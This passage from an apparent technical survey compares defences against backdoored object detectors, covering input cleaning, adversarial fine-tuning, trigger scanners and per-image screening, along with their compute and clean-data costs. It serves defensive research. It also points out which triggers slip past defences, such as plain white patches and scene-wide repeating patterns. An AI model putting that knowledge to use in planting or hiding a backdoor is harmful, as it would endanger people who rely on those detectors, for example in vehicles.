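If a camera system checks ten images a second and the method flags 5% of clean ones, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. Detector Cleanse flags an image as soon as one box looks abnormal, so crowded scenes would cause more false alarms. If each of ten clean objects had an independent 5% chance of falling outside the range, the method would flag the image 40% of the time.

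Even a correct alarm doesn't repair the detector's output. If TRACE flags an image in which a sticker hides a pedestrian from the detector, the car still has no box for the pedestrian. It could slow down or hand control to the driver, but then anyone with the sticker could force it to do so. For misclassification, the position that Detector Cleanse reports might at least let the software treat one box as unreliable and keep the others.

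Flagged images may be most useful after screening, when a defender with access to the weights tries to repair the model. A flagged image that really contains the trigger gives the defender an example of it, which most repair methods have to work without.

### Cleaning every image

Input cleaning avoids discarding images by altering every one to try to disable the trigger, then using the detector's output as usual. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu and colleagues tested four simple methods on their backdoored Faster R-CNN. JPEG compression discards fine detail, mean and median filters replace each pixel with the average or middle value of its neighbourhood, and NEO tries to find the trigger and cover it. The table gives the clean mAP and, for each attack goal, the ASR in percent.

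| Measure | No cleaning | JPEG | Mean filter | Median filter | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| ASR: remove all objects | 97.5 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| ASR: remove one class | 86.2 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 85.6 |
| ASR: mislabel all objects | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| ASR: turn one class into another | 80.6 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 79.1 |
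| ASR: add objects | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

None of the methods lowered any attack success rate by more than 1.5 points, and both filters raised all five rates. Clean mAP barely changed, whereas pruning the same detector cut it by about two thirds. The filters may have blurred the objects slightly more than they did the trigger, which would make the objects easier to suppress. Lu and colleagues conclude that the trigger is insensitive to small distortions.

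This trigger is unusually hard to remove because it repeats across the whole image. Covering one part leaves the other copies in place, so NEO was unlikely to work. A single sticker might be easier to remove.

*ODPure* tests that case with small patches and much stronger distortions. On a YOLOv5 detector trained on COCO, a moderate blur cut the success rate of a disappearance attack from 99.9% to 34.5%, but also lowered mAP to 42.8, about ten points below the undefended detector's score. Other distortions, such as added snow, preserved accuracy but hardly affected the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which distortion will work.

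The method therefore makes 45 versions of each image, using 15 kinds of distortion at three strengths, and repairs each version with an image-restoration model. The detector then runs on all of them. An object enters the final output only if about ten boxes of the same class are in roughly the same position, and the method keeps the most confident of those boxes. This threshold removes phantom objects that survive in only a few versions, while still recovering a hidden pedestrian who reappears in about a quarter of them.

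The next table gives the success rate after cleaning, as a range over YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on both PASCAL VOC and COCO.

| Attack goal | Chessboard (%) | Poké Ball picture (%) | Plain white patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1.5–17.4 | 19.8–46.0 | 52.9–72.6 |
| Disappearance | 18.9–28.0 | 17.8–35.1 | 24.4–56.4 |
| Generation | 0 | 6.7–29.2 | 37.0–57.0 |

With the chessboard trigger, mAP after cleaning stayed within three points of the clean score and was sometimes higher. In the one direct comparison, ZIP, a cleaning method built for classifiers, reduced the attack success rate to a similarly low level but left an mAP of only 30.6, compared with 52.0 for *ODPure*.

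Plain white patches are a serious weakness of this defence. They have no fine texture for the distortions to destroy, and the restoration model may preserve them as part of the scene. The paper's main text reports that the defence cuts the attack success rate for these patches by over 60%, but the detailed results show reductions of only 22 to 56%. An attacker needs no special skill to use a plain patch, and the *BadDet+* experiments use one, a blue square.

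The voting step may also produce double detections. *ODPure* groups boxes separately for each class, so if a triggered car appears as a person in 20 versions and as a car in the other 25, both boxes can reach the final output. This would explain why the misclassification attack with a white patch still succeeded 62% of the time with YOLOv5 on COCO, even though mAP recovered from 4.5 to 44.6. The true detection rate (TDR) and a count of objects that received both labels would together settle the question, but the published results include neither.

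## Computing time and clean data that each defence needs

Screening uses computing time on every image, whereas scanning, pruning and fine-tuning use it only once per detector, or once per attempt if the defender tries several settings.

| Defence | When the cost arises | What drives it | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based pruning | once | forward passes over clean images | not measured | – |
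| Ordinary fine-tuning | once | training epochs | not measured | – |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | once | 30 search steps per batch | 1.0–2.6 hours (estimate) | one H100 |
| ODSCAN | once | pairs of victim and target classes | 3–13 minutes | not given |
| Django | once | pairs of victim and target classes | 4–35 minutes | one RTX A6000 |
| DistScan | once | forward passes over clean images | not given | – |
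| TRACE | every image | about 80 detector runs per image | not given | four RTX 4090s |

The GPUs, the processors that run the networks, differ so much in speed that a twofold difference between two rows means little.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Dunnett and colleagues timed their repair on one H100 data-centre GPU. The table gives the average number of seconds per batch, measured over 64 batches of eight images.

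| Search, object choice | FCOS | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-branch, filtered (recommended) | 2.30 | 4.91 | 1.98 |
| Soft-branch, random | 2.76 | 6.10 | 2.02 |
| Loss maximisation, filtered | 2.27 | 4.11 | 1.35 |
| Loss maximisation, random | 2.40 | 6.15 | 2.14 |

In the recommended variant, the search for perturbations takes 88 to 93% of the time. Each of its 30 steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole detector. Freezing the backbone doesn't remove its backward pass, because the search changes pixels and the gradient reaches them through the backbone. The two repair terms add less than 0.2%.

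Filtered selection was faster than random selection in all six comparisons, even though it has to check the objects first. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the speed to quicker matching between a confidently detected object and its predictions, which saves time at every search step.

No time is reported for a complete repair, but the batch times allow an estimate. The main Pascal VOC repairs used 500 clean images for 30 epochs (passes through the images). With batches of eight, that is 63 batches per epoch and 1,890 in total.

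| Clean images | Batches | FCOS | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (Pascal VOC) | 1,890 | 72 minutes | 2.6 hours | 62 minutes |
| 100 (traffic signs) | 390 | 15 minutes | 32 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 (COCO) | 3,750 | 2.4 hours | 5.1 hours | – |

The actual repairs used batches of 16, which halves the number of batches but makes each one slower. The COCO row also assumes 30 epochs.

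The measured times may leave out part of the weight update. For FCOS with loss maximisation and random selection, the search takes 99.46% of the 2.40 seconds, which leaves 13 milliseconds for everything else. A single search step takes about 80 milliseconds, and the update must process both the clean and the perturbed images. If the update takes as long as two search steps, the estimates are about 7% too low.

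Tuning adds far more computing time. Testing every combination of three weights for the repair terms, three perturbation limits, and two search targets (the original and the updated model) requires 18 repairs. On 500 images, these would take about 22 hours for FCOS and 46 hours for DINO.

### Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning

The benchmark doesn't report times for the simpler repairs, but they can be estimated from the time per search step, since a search step does roughly the same work as an ordinary training step. In the recommended variant, a search step takes about 0.07 seconds for FCOS, 0.15 for DINO and 0.06 for YOLOv5. At those speeds, 1,890 steps of plain fine-tuning would take about 2 to 5 minutes. FT-SAM would take about twice as long because it computes two gradients per update.

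Activation-based pruning needs no gradients, only one pass over the clean images to rank the channels and another after each round of pruning to check accuracy. One pass over 500 images should take less than 10 seconds even for DINO, so testing nine pruning levels would take under two minutes. Checking accuracy after pruning each channel could take hours for a layer with 2,000 channels.

These repairs are much cheaper than adversarial fine-tuning, but on Pascal VOC they left the backdoor largely intact.

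The module reset by Zhang, Liang and Li should take about as much computing time as the fine-tuning that follows it, but they report too little about the fine-tuning to estimate that time.

### Scanning

The computing time for trigger inversion depends mainly on how many pairs of victim and target classes the defender searches. The next table compares Neural Cleanse, searching all pairs, with ODSCAN and Django, the two scanners that first draw up a shortlist. Cheng and colleagues measured Neural Cleanse and ODSCAN, and Shen and colleagues measured Django.

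| Dataset | Detector | Neural Cleanse, all pairs (hours) | ODSCAN (minutes) | Django (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic street scenes | SSD | 8.2 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Synthetic street scenes | Faster R-CNN | 40.6 | 13.2 | 35.5 |
| Synthetic street scenes | DETR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| COCO | SSD | 119.7 | 4.2 | 24.6 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 166.7 | 7.2 | – |
| Aerial photographs | SSD | 2.2 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
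| Aerial photographs | Faster R-CNN | 12.7 | 10.2 | 23.8 |

Cheng and colleagues describe ODSCAN as about 500 times faster than scanners that try every pair of classes. Based on the average times in their table, it is about 420 times faster than Neural Cleanse, and the speedup is much larger on COCO than on datasets with fewer classes.

Nearly all of the time ODSCAN saves over Neural Cleanse comes from scanning only a shortlist of class pairs. Neural Cleanse takes about 68 seconds for each of COCO's 6,320 class pairs when it scans an SSD detector. ODSCAN takes about 250 seconds for five pairs, or 50 seconds per pair, including the time to choose them.

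Django keeps about 93 pairs on COCO, which helps explain why it takes longer there. Hardware may also explain some of the difference, but Cheng and colleagues don't name a GPU alongside their times.

Shen and colleagues stopped every scan after one hour. Neural Cleanse would complete less than 1% of its search on a COCO detector in that time, so its detection score without a shortlist is weak evidence of how well the method detects backdoors. With Django's shortlist, Neural Cleanse finished in 35 minutes on the COCO detectors, so that comparison is fairer.

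Classifiers need fewer searches than object detectors because a scanner can test one target label at a time. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports 66 seconds per label for patch triggers on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using one V100, an older data-centre GPU. Scanning all ten labels would take about 11 minutes.

More computing time doesn't help when a defence searches for the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues increased ODSCAN's optimisation from 30 to 100 iterations on scene-level attacks, and it still recovered no meaningful trigger.

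The DistScan scanner needs no optimisation. For Faster R-CNN, it runs the detector on 200 cropped objects for PASCAL VOC or 800 for COCO. At the speeds measured for FCOS, 800 images would take less than 10 seconds, plus loading time.

The most demanding step in DistScan is obtaining the clean detectors that set its threshold. Weight analysis scans a detector in seconds, but that doesn't include the work of obtaining the example detectors it also needs.

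### Screening every image

By default, TRACE uses 30 blended backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted stop signs. Each round places several signs at once, so 80 detector runs per image are enough. Zhang and colleagues found that more backgrounds and rounds improved detection but took longer, and chose these numbers as a compromise. They don't report the running time in seconds.

Screening images from a camera that takes ten a second would require 800 extra detector runs a second. If one GPU can process 100 images a second, the operator would need eight GPUs for the screening alone.

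Other screening methods also run the detector many times. According to *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"*, STRIP makes 100 altered copies of each image and TeCo makes 75. Both come from classifier research. Detector Cleanse makes 100 copies for every predicted box, so an image with eight boxes needs 800 runs. *ODPure* needs only 45 runs, but it also passes each copy through an image-restoration model.

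Screening soon takes more computing time than a repair. Adversarial fine-tuning on 500 images takes about 480,000 forward and backward passes, counting 30 search steps and two passes for the update. If each forward and backward pass takes as long as three forward passes, the repair takes as long as 1.44 million detector runs. TRACE reaches that number after screening 18,000 images, or half an hour of video at ten images a second.

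### How much clean data the repair needs

Dunnett and colleagues repeated their repair with fewer clean images, using 2.5% and 1.25% of the training data instead of 5%. The table gives medians for the two search methods, each used with filtered selection and the repair terms. Attack success rate (ASR) and true detection rate (TDR) are in percent, and RmAP is the clean mAP ratio.

| Clean images | Soft-branch: ASR | Soft-branch: TDR | Soft-branch: RmAP | Loss maximisation: ASR | Loss maximisation: TDR | Loss maximisation: RmAP |
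|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 500 | 16.3 | 67.6 | 0.900 | 25.4 | 56.5 | 0.953 |
| Pascal VOC, 250 | 23.9 | 65.6 | 0.880 | 28.3 | 60.9 | 0.955 |
| Pascal VOC, 125 | 26.9 | 54.3 | 0.862 | 37.6 | 50.8 | 0.935 |
| Traffic signs, 100 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 0.905 | 5.9 | 91.2 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 15.1 | 93.1 | 0.876 | 8.9 | 89.3 | 0.821 |
| Traffic signs, 25 | 10.8 | 86.9 | 0.918 | 43.3 | 66.0 | 0.847 |

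On Pascal VOC, the recommended soft-branch repair gets steadily worse as the clean set shrinks. The median ASR rises from 16.3% to 26.9%, and the loss of clean accuracy grows from 10% to 14%. The method still removes far more of the backdoor with 125 images than plain fine-tuning does with 500.

The traffic-sign results are less regular. The ASR rises from 3.7% with the largest set to 10.8% with the smallest, but the highest ASR and the lowest RmAP both occur with 50 images. With so few images, the results probably depend heavily on which ones are chosen, so the median for any one size is only a rough guide.

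On traffic signs, loss maximisation no longer has an advantage in clean accuracy when less data is available. With 25 images, its ASR is four times that of soft-branch minimisation, and its TDR and RmAP are lower.

The repair terms also matter more when data is scarce. Without them, loss maximisation on Pascal VOC left an attack success rate of 35.6% with 500 images and 82.2% with 125.

Some of these losses may come from shorter training. If the number of epochs stayed at 30, using a quarter of the images also meant making about a quarter of the weight updates, and the FCOS repair would have taken 18 minutes instead of 72. Training for more epochs on the small sets would show whether the losses come from having fewer images or fewer updates, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

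### Clean data for scanning and screening

Scanning can require as many clean images as repair. ODSCAN usually uses 20 images per class and Django 10, so COCO's 80 classes would require up to 1,600 and 800 images respectively, or fewer if one image serves for several classes. The COCO repairs used 1,000 images. At COCO's average of 7.7 objects per image, someone would have to draw and label about 7,700 boxes for those repairs.

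TRACE needs only public images, including 80 reference images for COCO, and no labelled boxes. Detector Cleanse needs 100 object samples, and Zhang and colleagues used another 500 clean images to set its normal range.

### Comparison with retraining

A defender with a complete, trustworthy training set could discard the suspect detector and train a new one. None of these papers compares how long that takes with how long a repair takes on the same hardware, but counting passes gives a rough comparison.

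Adversarial fine-tuning needs about 32 passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. An epoch of repair on 5% of the data therefore takes about 1.6 times as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training on the whole dataset. Retraining for the same 30 epochs would take less computation than the repair.

But new detectors often need more epochs. Zhang and colleagues trained DETR for 200, which at this rate would take about four times as much computing time as the repair. On COCO, the repair uses less than 1% of the 118,000 training images, so 200 epochs of retraining would take about 25 times as much.

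Repair mainly saves labelled data, since a buyer with 500 clean images can't train a good detector from scratch. But the buyer could instead fine-tune a detector from a trusted source on those images, which would take minutes and leave no backdoor to remove. The benchmark doesn't compare the accuracy of such a detector with that of a repaired one. Repair is worthwhile only if the suspect detector has abilities that the buyer can't get from a trusted one.
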